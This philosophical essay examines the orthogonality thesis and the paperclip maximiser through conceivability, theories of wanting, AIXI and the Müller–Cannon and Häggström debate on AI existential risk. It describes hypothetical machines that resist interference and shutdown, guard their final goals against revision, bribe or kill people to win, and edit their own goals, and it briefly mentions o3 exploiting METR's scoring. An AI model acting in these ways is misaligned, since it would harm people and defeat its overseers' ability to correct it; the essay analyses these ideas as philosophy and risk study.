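Philosophers have tried to say when imagining something is good evidence that it is possible. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Stephen Yablo's criterion, on which we may judge something possible if we can imagine a world that we take to verify it, or make it true. A mental picture isn't enough for this. If I imagine a mountain of paperclips beside a box labelled "AI", nothing in the scene verifies that an intelligent machine made them, since a stamping press could have made the same mountain. I would have to imagine the machine's learning and planning as well.

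Peter van Inwagen objects that we can't describe far-fetched cases in enough detail to meet this standard. To imagine transparent iron, one of his examples, we would have to imagine how iron atoms could let light through, and few people have any idea how. Picturing a clear bar and calling it iron isn't enough. The paperclip maximiser may be a similar case, because we can imagine what it says to a steel supplier but nobody can describe the program that produces the conversation.

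*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* replies that van Inwagen's argument would also threaten everyday judgements about what is possible, since someone who says that the table could have been by the window hasn't imagined its atoms either. The reply has some force, although we have seen tables near windows but no superintelligent machines. In any case, van Inwagen doubts whether the machine could exist, not whether the word "intelligent" would apply to it.

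The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes what is conceivable at first glance from what is *ideally* conceivable, meaning that even perfect reasoning would find no contradiction in it. Dividing any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass is conceivable only in the first sense. People looked for a method for some two thousand years before Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that none exists.

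Chalmers thinks ideal conceivability is the better guide to what is possible, but only in a very broad sense of "possible". An object moving at more than a billion metres per second is conceivable, but the laws of physics forbid it.

Bostrom seems to be reporting a first impression when he calls the maximiser easy to conceive. The lack of any known contradiction after years of argument is some evidence for him, but not proof. The refuser is in a weaker position, because if she can't conceive of the maximiser because the idea contradicts itself, she ought to be able to show the contradiction. She could do so in one line if "intelligent" meant, among other things, "having sensible ends", but whether it means this is the question we started with. Conceivability can't settle the meaning of the word, since we need the meaning before we can tell whether the description contains a contradiction.

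### Alien values in stories

People sometimes won't imagine something even though they could. Philosophers call this "imaginative resistance". Readers of fiction accept talking foxes and time machines, but Kendall Walton noticed that they balk if the narrator says that a mother did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. They conclude that something is wrong with the narrator, rather than that murder is right in the world of the story.

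Tamar Gendler thinks readers are mainly unwilling to go along, because they suspect the author wants them to adopt the same attitude in real life. Other philosophers think readers are unable to. Yablo gives an example that doesn't involve morality. Some children are hunting for a list of objects and still need an oval. One of them picks up a five-pointed maple leaf, and the narrator says it is the oval they need. We resist this because we know what "oval" means and so can't make the leaf oval in the story, not because we fear being corrupted.

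Someone who won't call the maximiser intelligent could have either of two reasons. She might not want to say anything respectful about a machine that kills people for their iron. Or the meaning of "intelligent", as she uses the word, might exclude anything with such a stupid goal, as the meaning of "oval" excludes anything square.

But the paperclip story requires readers to accept less than Walton's narrator does. Readers have no difficulty with a *character* who thinks it right to kill a baby girl, and novels contain many people with appalling values. In the paperclip story, they need only accept that a machine pursues paperclips as if paperclips mattered more than people, which is more like accepting a character than accepting that paperclips do matter more. If a reader understands this and still resists, she is probably resisting the word "intelligent", which she may be using partly to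 judge the machine's ends.

Resistance doesn't always come from meaning, either. In a 2014 study, Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada found that the genre of a story affects how much readers resist its moral claims. Genre presumably wouldn't matter if the resistance came from meaning, since a three-sided square would be just as hard to accept in a myth as in a detective story.

### A saucer of mud

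The best case for a real boundary begins with the word "want". In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. We might suggest that the mud is a symbol of something, or that he likes the smell. If he rejects all such suggestions and says he just happens to want it, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. To understand a person as wanting something, we need some account of what he finds desirable in it.

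Anscombe's condition excludes only ends that have nothing at all to recommend them to the person who has them. Wicked ends can meet it. She even makes sense of Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil, be thou my good", because he sees something good in evil, namely that by choosing it he submits to nobody. The maximiser's end does seem to be excluded, since the maximiser doesn't find paperclips pretty or enjoy having them around.

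One could reply that reasons have to stop somewhere. If a woman says that she drinks tea because it is pleasant, we don't ask what the pleasure is for. Perhaps we stop there only because we like pleasure too, and a maximiser would stop at paperclips in the same way. Anscombe could answer that "it's pleasant" tells us what attracts the woman to tea, while "it's a paperclip" only restates the machine's goal. That seems right about conversations between people. But she also says that the most basic sign of wanting is trying to get, and the maximiser tries to get paperclips on an enormous scale.

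The American philosopher Donald Davidson arrived at a similar limit by asking how we work out what anyone believes and wants. Suppose a machine bends a piece of wire. It might want a paperclip and believe that this is how to make one. Or it might want a fish hook and be mistaken about what fish hooks look like. Its behaviour fits both explanations and many others, so we need some assumptions about the machine to choose between them. Davidson thought we have to assume that a creature is mostly reasonable by our own standards. In "Mental Events" (1970), he says we look for a theory that makes the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". If no such theory comes close to fitting a creature, we have no basis for saying that it believes or wants anything.

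Davidson requires only that a creature make sense on the whole, and he allows for some peculiar attitudes among many ordinary ones. The maximiser meets this standard quite well, although it certainly doesn't love the good. It believes the same physics as we do, prefers cheap steel to expensive steel, and keeps its appointments, so a supplier might deal with it for years without noticing anything odd.

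The refuser can object that all these sensible preferences exist only to serve a pointless one. She can draw on a remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* that people sometimes disobey orders, but it doesn't follow that everyone could disobey every order, because the idea of an order would then lose its purpose. Similarly, perhaps we can make sense of one pointless desire in a person only because most of her other desires have a point. If so, a creature whose desires all served a pointless one would have no desires at all.

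This may be the deepest reason for thinking there is a boundary. But if nobody ever obeyed orders, it would be useless to treat anything as an order, whereas treating the maximiser as wanting paperclips lets us predict that it will bid for the iron mine and ignore the gold mine, unless it plans to sell the gold.

Suppose Anscombe and Davidson are right anyway, and the maximiser falls outside their limits. Then it doesn't want paperclips, because it doesn't want anything. It would lack intelligence for much the same reason a rock does, which is that it has no mind. But then we couldn't call it stupid or obsessed, any more than we could a rock.

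Most people who refuse to call the machine intelligent say this is because paperclips are all it wants, which credits it with wanting them. They would have to drop this claim to draw on Anscombe or Davidson, and they would also have to explain what is designing the factories if nothing there has a purpose. Bostrom's condition for having a motive is far less demanding. He suggests only that the motive may need to play a part in how the agent makes its decisions, as the maximiser's goal obviously does.

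### A million dollars a clip

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also try to show that a paperclip maximiser is possible by starting from abilities we know are possible, rather than relying on imagination. In Arbital's story, aliens pay a million dollars for each paperclip. People could respond by estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce and looking for a plan that produces a great many. So ordinary minds can do the planning that a paperclip maximiser needs. Arbital infers that some possible agent could do the same planning without being paid, simply because it wants paperclips.

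The argument doesn't cover every goal. For example, no amount of money would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Arbital claims only that having a goal need not add to the difficulty of achieving it.

The weak form of this claim is that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form is that such an agent also needn't be twisted or inefficient, or have anything wrong with its ability to reflect. A refuser should dispute the strong form. Suppose that a machine could go on wanting paperclips only if something prevented it from noticing how pointless they were. People working for the aliens would need no such blind spot, because they know they are doing it for the money. They might then think more clearly than the machine, and the strong form would be false. The story can't rule this out, because the people in it still want money rather than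 paperclips for their own sake.

Arbital tries to fill the gap with another story, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that people will if he takes it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to turn itself into a friend of humanity for a similar reason, since there would be fewer paperclips. Gandhi understands the other goal completely, so the story shows that an agent can think clearly about a different goal without adopting it. But Gandhi's own goal survives reflection, and a refuser may doubt that the goal of making paperclips would.

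Even people who worry about dangerous AI disagree about how far to trust these arguments. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls 99% confidence in the thesis "way too high". But he adds that if some goals turn out to be unworkable for a very capable machine, human values are a more likely example than paperclips, which is the opposite of what the refuser would expect.

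In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues from the other direction by listing what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that there is some goal that no efficient program in our world could have, that a human society with huge resources and a million years could not produce such a program, and that a rich society with a strong motive to achieve the goal itself could not do so. Armstrong thinks the last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature. He is surely right that people can organise themselves for almost any purpose if someone gives them a reason. But the motive he suggests in a footnote is a threat from some powerful being, so his society, like the one in Arbital's story, has a further reason for pursuing the goal.

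### An agent with a replaceable goal

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, has no further reason for pursuing its goal. It starts with every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. Each program gets a weight, which halves for every extra bit in the program's length. AIXI then uses the programs to predict what would happen if it followed each possible plan, and chooses the plan with the highest value:

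value of a plan = the sum, over all programs that fit the observations, of 2^(−length) × the reward that the program predicts for the plan

Suppose AIXI can press a red button or a blue one, and its reward is the number of paperclips that will appear on its camera. Only two programs fit what it has seen. One is 3 bits long and has a weight of 1/8, and the other is 5 bits long and has a weight of 1/32.

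| | Red button | Blue button |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips predicted by the 3-bit program | 2 | 4 |
| Paperclips predicted by the 5-bit program | 10 | 0 |
| Value if the goal is paperclips | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Staples predicted by the 3-bit program | 1 | 3 |
| Staples predicted by the 5-bit program | 0 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is staples | 0.125 | 0.5 |

When AIXI is rewarded for paperclips, the red button is worth 2 × 1/8 + 10 × 1/32 = 0.5625 and the blue button 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, so it presses red. If we reward it for staples instead, it presses blue. This changes only what AIXI counts, not the programs, their weights or their predictions.

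We can fully specify an agent that learns and plans for a fixed goal, however silly the goal is. So an agent can learn and plan well without coming to care about anything sensible. This follows from the specification, so we don't have to imagine such an agent to show it.

However, no computer could run AIXI. Armstrong suggests imagining an agent like AIXI whose job is to design a machine for our world that shares its goal. If it succeeded, such a machine would be possible, even though its designer isn't. But we don't know that it would succeed, and Armstrong admits that his paper doesn't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. Arbital describes more recent designs for agents that can also reflect on themselves. As of early 2017, the computing time for the best of these grew doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it had to consider. If a statement of size n takes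 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 10 takes about 10^308.

The goal of the agent in the example, too, is strictly for its camera to show paperclips, so a large photograph of them held in front of the lens would meet that goal just as well. Arbital similarly concedes that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, can have goals only about its own sensory data. To get a true paperclip maximiser, someone would have to specify a goal about the world outside the camera.

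A refuser can also accept all the mathematics and still deny that AIXI is intelligent. AIXI tries every possible program, which may seem as mindless as Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a store of conversations. This objection, like Block's, does not depend on the system's goal.

### Four tests of a refusal

None of these arguments tells us why a particular person won't call the maximiser intelligent. It may be quicker to ask her some questions:

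1. Does she still refuse after hearing a detailed description of what the machine can do?
2. Does she still refuse if there is nothing to disapprove of, for example because the machine works in an empty galaxy where it harms nobody?
3. Would she refuse in the same way if a human being had the same goal?
4. Can she name a capacity that the machine lacks, other than having a better goal?

If she agrees to call the machine intelligent after reading the journalist's interview, she had probably been picturing a simpler machine. If she agrees only when the machine moves to the empty galaxy, she was reluctant to compliment a killer. In either case, her initial refusal is weak evidence about what "intelligent" means.

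She may suspect that a man like Rawls's grass counter has a hidden motive, so we have to tell her that he doesn't. If she then calls the man intelligent but not the machine, she is objecting to machines rather than to pointless goals.

Someone who refuses to call the machine intelligent might name a capacity she thinks it lacks. If that capacity is understanding people or learning from mistakes, she has been imagining a different machine, because the one described has both. If she says the machine can't see that paperclips are worthless, we can ask what mistakes it would make as a result. Unless she can point to one, she has only restated its goal.

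A refuser who holds firm on the first three questions and names no missing capacity is the most likely to be following a rule about meaning. She can imagine the machine, she isn't punishing it, and she treats people and machines alike. She won't call anything with such a goal intelligent, just as she won't call the maple leaf oval. But she may be the only one who follows this rule. We can find out by asking other competent speakers, and by asking her about more familiar cases, such as a grandmaster who cares only about chess.

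The tests can also mislead us, because a long and charming description might talk someone out of a sound judgement. It therefore matters how she explains her change of mind. If she says, "I hadn't realised it could do that", she has learned something about the machine, but if she says, "I suppose you could call it that", she may only have got used to our way of talking.

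## Does it matter which sense of the word is used?

Someone may pass all four tests and continue to refuse to call the paperclip maximiser intelligent, yet agree with Bostrom about everything it would do. It is then fair to ask why her choice of word matters.

In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter describes conversations with people who were sure that a smart AI could tell right from wrong. The commenter asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that goes through every possible action and mechanically chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, it might find a way to turn the whole world into a paperclip factory, and it would resist anyone who interfered. The other person objects that this machine "would not be truly intelligent". The commenter answers, "Who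 cares about definitions of words?", because we would be in just as much trouble if somebody built it. The other person then agrees that the machine could be very dangerous, but calls it "super-efficient" and still not intelligent.

### Barring the word

A dispute is verbal if the people in it agree about the facts and disagree only about how to describe them. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, uses an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Distinguishing these two senses resolves the dispute.

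Chalmers suggests a test for disputes of this kind:

1. Bar the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that was part of their original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute isn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

He allows an exception when a language has no other words for restating the disagreement. For example, people whose only moral word was "good" couldn't restate a moral disagreement without it. But English has many other words for what machines can do.

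By the end of the LessWrong dialogue, the two people disagree only about words. If we bar "intelligent", "smart" and "clever", both will say that the machine could take over the world, that it would resist us and that we should be afraid of it. At the start they also disagreed about how the machine would behave, because one of them expected it to behave well, but that person gave up this view on hearing what it would do.

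Other critics of the paperclip maximiser disagree with Bostrom about more than the meaning of "intelligence". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes intelligence as the knowledge, heuristics and reasoning that an agent uses to achieve its goals, which is close to Bostrom's own usage. The paper still denies that a machine with one trivial goal could have such broad abilities, and that claim can be stated without using the word "intelligence".

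Another participant in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* doubts that the machine would use factories, and suggests it might instead put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and report that it had made infinitely many, or edit its own program so that its goal counted as achieved. The dialogue's author replies that a machine could distinguish what happens in the world from its own record of it, and choose actions for their effects on the world. They argue about this at length without needing to settle what "intelligent" means.

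A verbal dispute can still have a right answer. Chalmers imagines that both people arguing about the squirrel use "go round" to mean whatever other English speakers mean by it. One of them is then wrong about English, but they still agree about where the man and the squirrel went. He also mentions Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael is wrong by modern usage, but calling the whale a fish doesn't change its ability to sink his ship.

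### When the name makes a difference

However, whether we call such a system intelligent can matter in practice. Chalmers points out that we can't set aside a dispute about a word if it appears in a law or a contract. Suppose that a treaty banned "superintelligent machines" without defining them. The owner of a paperclip maximiser could argue that nothing so single-minded is intelligent, and a court would have to decide what the word meant. The drafters could avoid this by listing the abilities they were worried about.

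Chalmers also describes merely verbal *agreement*, in which people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. A minister and an engineer might both say their country should build a superintelligent machine. If the minister thinks only a machine with good sense counts as superintelligent, she will believe she has agreed to a much safer machine than the one the engineer has in mind.

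One reader of the LessWrong dialogue asks why people who fear unintelligent but very efficient machines should complain to AI researchers, who generally aren't trying to build them. This is a reasonable question about what researchers are likely to build, but the answer can't depend only on what they would count as success, because they could build such a machine by accident while trying to build something better.

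### The doctor and the historian

Even without treaties and ministers, an argument can fail because a word changes its meaning halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this happens in the standard argument that AI could wipe us out. With the two senses of "intelligence" marked, the argument goes as follows:

1. AI with **general** superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
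2. Any level of **instrumental** intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning a risk of extinction.

Müller and Cannon take the premise about control to be about general intelligence, because it involves imagining something like ourselves but far more capable. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom explains in terms of finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on these readings, but say that the conclusion doesn't follow.

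We can see why from a sillier argument. A doctor will take out your appendix tomorrow. A doctor may have studied nothing but medieval history. So someone who has studied nothing but medieval history may take out your appendix tomorrow. Both premises can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about physicians and the second is about people with doctorates.

One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever holds for the part should hold for the whole. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then cover only the instrumental part. A horse's legs could carry it over a cliff as easily as into a stable, but we can't conclude that the horse is equally likely to go to either, because the rest of the horse may affect where it goes.

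This is a good objection to the argument as they state it. Repairing the argument would require using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises, and they try this with each sense.

### The sand counter thinks again

If both premises are about general intelligence, the premise about goals means that an agent with all our mental abilities and more could pursue any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Even a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing.

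They say that anyone defending the premise would have to claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. They reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

General intelligence is compatible with changing one's goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some highly intelligent agents could keep theirs. Similarly, some people who learn to cook become vegetarians, but this doesn't show that every sufficiently good cook would.

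Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent can have. It could be true even if a machine can think very well about goals, including its own, but Müller and Cannon also take it to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals.

### A machine that only wants to win at Go

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could be superintelligent in this sense, and point out that some already are within narrow limits. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but nobody considers it a threat to human life.

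Such a machine would have to look beyond the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon discuss a story by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in which a chess computer realises that it would win more games if it had more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or decide that killing everyone was the safest way to win. They describe this as moving to a wider "frame", or view of what is relevant to the problem.

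They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and the problem he has to solve hardly changes. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as a battle develops, and may decide to lose it to win the war. They think an AI that can change frames as the general does has general intelligence, so it should also be able to question its goals.

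They then imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories, it can work out that it should rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it never thinks that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, that people should keep their promises, or that some things matter more than Go. They ask why its thinking should stop there, and the limit does look arbitrary if the machine is unable to have these thoughts.

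But the example of the general supports Müller and Cannon's argument less than they think. She gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has revised an instrumental goal and kept her final one. Omohundro's chess computer does the same when it switches from pursuing bishops to pursuing power stations. Müller and Cannon don't give much reason to expect that a system able to revise its instrumental goals could also revise its final ones. They may be using "goal" in two senses, much as they say the standard argument does with "intelligence".

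Real machines also provide some evidence that a system can look beyond its task without showing better judgement. When o3 exploited the scoring in METR's tests, it was certainly looking beyond the task it had been set, though it is only a partial example because it doesn't have a single final goal.

### Counting the paperclips first

Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon's paper in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He responds separately to each of the four suggestions about reflecting on goals.

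| Suggestion about a superintelligent machine | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It couldn't reflect on its goals | False by definition, because it can do any thinking that we can |
| It could, but wouldn't | It would often think about instrumental goals. How often it would think about its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design |
| It would reflect, but never revise its final goal | Nearly true. It would revise that goal rarely or never, apart from some special situations |
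| It would revise its goals, but not act on the new ones | This makes no sense, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

Most of his argument is about goal revision. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Switching would probably mean closing its factories and making fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

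This explains how a machine could be capable of changing its mind and never do so, provided it has no other standard. Häggström says the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors pressed him on this, asking why such a brilliant machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. The goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by a measure of worth it already had.

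Häggström's answer correctly describes the thought experiment, but it can't show that a machine with the simpler goal is possible. Someone could similarly defend the belief that no true Catholic ever leaves the Church by saying that everyone who left had never been a true Catholic. Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

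### An offer from a stronger machine

Häggström also describes a case in which the maximiser *would* change its goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own final goal. The maximiser can't fake the change, because the kidnapper can read its source code. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will make a heap of 10^17 paperclips and look after it. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

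According to Häggström, this works on both classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not on functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Part of the motivation for that theory is that an agent might protect itself from blackmail, because there is less to gain from threatening a machine if everyone knows it never gives in to threats.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, uses cases like this to distinguish a strong version of the orthogonality thesis from a weak one. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in *any* environment. On the weak version, for more or less any such pair there is *some* environment in which they can go together. The kidnapping is a counterexample to the strong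 version, because a very intelligent machine can't keep wanting only paperclips for long in a world with that kidnapper. It doesn't affect the weak version, since most environments have no such kidnapper.

The story gives Müller and Cannon some support, because it shows that a highly intelligent machine's final goal isn't necessarily permanent and that the machine can give it up for a reason. But the machine gives up its goal only because doing so will lead to more paperclips. If the kidnapper had wanted staples instead of ecosystems, the maximiser would have become a staple maximiser just as promptly, and its new goal would be no more sensible than the old one.

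### "Yes, but so what"

Häggström thinks that all this reasoning, including the reasoning that leads the maximiser to give up paperclips, is instrumental. He therefore suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample. If he is right, "intelligence" can have the same sense in both premises of the risk argument.

Müller and Cannon's most likely counterexample is ethical reasoning, so he has to explain how AlphaGo+++ would reason about promises and honour. He distinguishes being able to consider whether a claim is true from being able to conclude that it is. The machine can consider any claim that we can. Whether it can conclude that a claim is true depends partly on whether the claim is true, because intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods. For example, a more intelligent machine would find it harder to believe that the moon is made of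 green cheese.

He then says that for a machine whose only aim is to win at Go, "better" means "wins more games of Go", so if keeping a promise doesn't affect the number of wins, it is false that keeping it is better. This isn't very convincing, because if the machine's opponent says that it is better to keep promises, she isn't talking about Go, and a machine that understood people would know that.

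Häggström's argument works better when he gives moral claims a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. One of his examples is the claim that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could easily work out that this is true, but Häggström expects it to answer "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. It could have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, and defend each of them, without acting any differently.

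We can compare this with an atheist who is the world's leading expert on the rules of religious fasting. She answers believers' hardest questions better than any priest could, but she eats lunch on fast days. That doesn't show any flaw in her reasoning about fasts, because she can know what the rules require without being motivated to follow them.

Häggström grants that most of his reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that motivated anyone intelligent enough to grasp them. He doubts that such truths exist but is not certain, and he argues that this uncertainty lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but not to zero.

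Some of the remaining disagreement is verbal. We can replace the phrase "ethical reasoning" with two more specific terms. An agent has *moral expertise* if it can apply moral principles to new cases, find inconsistencies in them and predict what thoughtful people will conclude. It has *moral responsiveness* if it also acts on the answers it reaches. The paperclip maximiser can have moral expertise but not moral responsiveness. Müller and Cannon might say that a superintelligence needs both, because ethics is one of the domains in which it must surpass us. On that definition, the maximiser isn't a superintelligence, however good it is at everything else.

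Counting moral responsiveness as part of intelligence would make the premise about control harder to defend. The premise would then be that people will build a machine that surpasses us in moral responsiveness as well as in science and strategy, and we can't infer that from progress in science and strategy alone. It would also leave out the machine we have most reason to fear, one that lacks moral responsiveness but can do everything else a superintelligence can.

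A machine that acted on its moral conclusions would not necessarily spare us either. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though extinction might come about without harming anyone. Häggström mentions Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if only pleasure mattered. A machine that acted on that view would have strong reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient way to produce it.

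### The argument without the word

The doctor argument fails because its premises are about different people. We can prevent this in the argument about AI by dropping "intelligence" and saying what the machine can do:

1. People may build a machine that can plan, do research and manipulate people so well that nobody can stop it.
2. That machine may have a final goal that it can best achieve by doing something that kills everyone.
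3. So there is a risk that a machine will kill everyone.

Both premises are about the same machine, so each word must mean the same thing in both. Many people already use the terms in roughly this way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes artificial general intelligence as capabilities comparable to human intelligence, and superintelligence as capabilities that surpass it.

The conclusion is about a risk, so we can assign probabilities to the premises. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in five chance that people will build such a machine, and a one in ten chance that it would have a deadly goal if they did. The risk is then 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50, or 2%. Müller and Cannon can no longer object that the argument is invalid, so they have to argue that a machine with all these abilities would reconsider its goal and reject it, which would make the one in ten much smaller.

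They have given roughly this answer to readers who objected to the paper. They say that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, that a machine would need a good deal of generality to threaten the whole species, and that a machine with that much generality could no longer have just any goal. They have also accepted that the argument may require only that the machine could be out of control, not that it would be.

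Müller and Cannon's answer is about machines rather than words, and it could be true. But the restated argument needs only a reasonable chance that such a machine would have a deadly goal, not that it could have any goal at all. A great many goals would be deadly if a sufficiently powerful machine pursued them without caring about us. They would have to show that reflection removes nearly all of these goals, but their examples show only that people sometimes change their minds.

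Defenders of the argument also need to establish a claim about the machines that people are likely to build in this world. The weak version of the orthogonality thesis isn't enough, because an environment in which a highly intelligent machine can have making paperclips as its only goal might be nothing like ours. The strong version is more than they need. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is right that arguments for a mere possibility don't establish what is likely.

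Müller and Cannon concede that instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly, but they say this would not be because of superintelligence. If we also stop using the word "superintelligence", they and Häggström still disagree about whether a machine could be capable enough to kill everyone and yet never come to care that it shouldn't. One could start to investigate this by training machines to reason better about ethics and seeing whether they also act on their conclusions more often, especially when that means giving up something they were trained to pursue.
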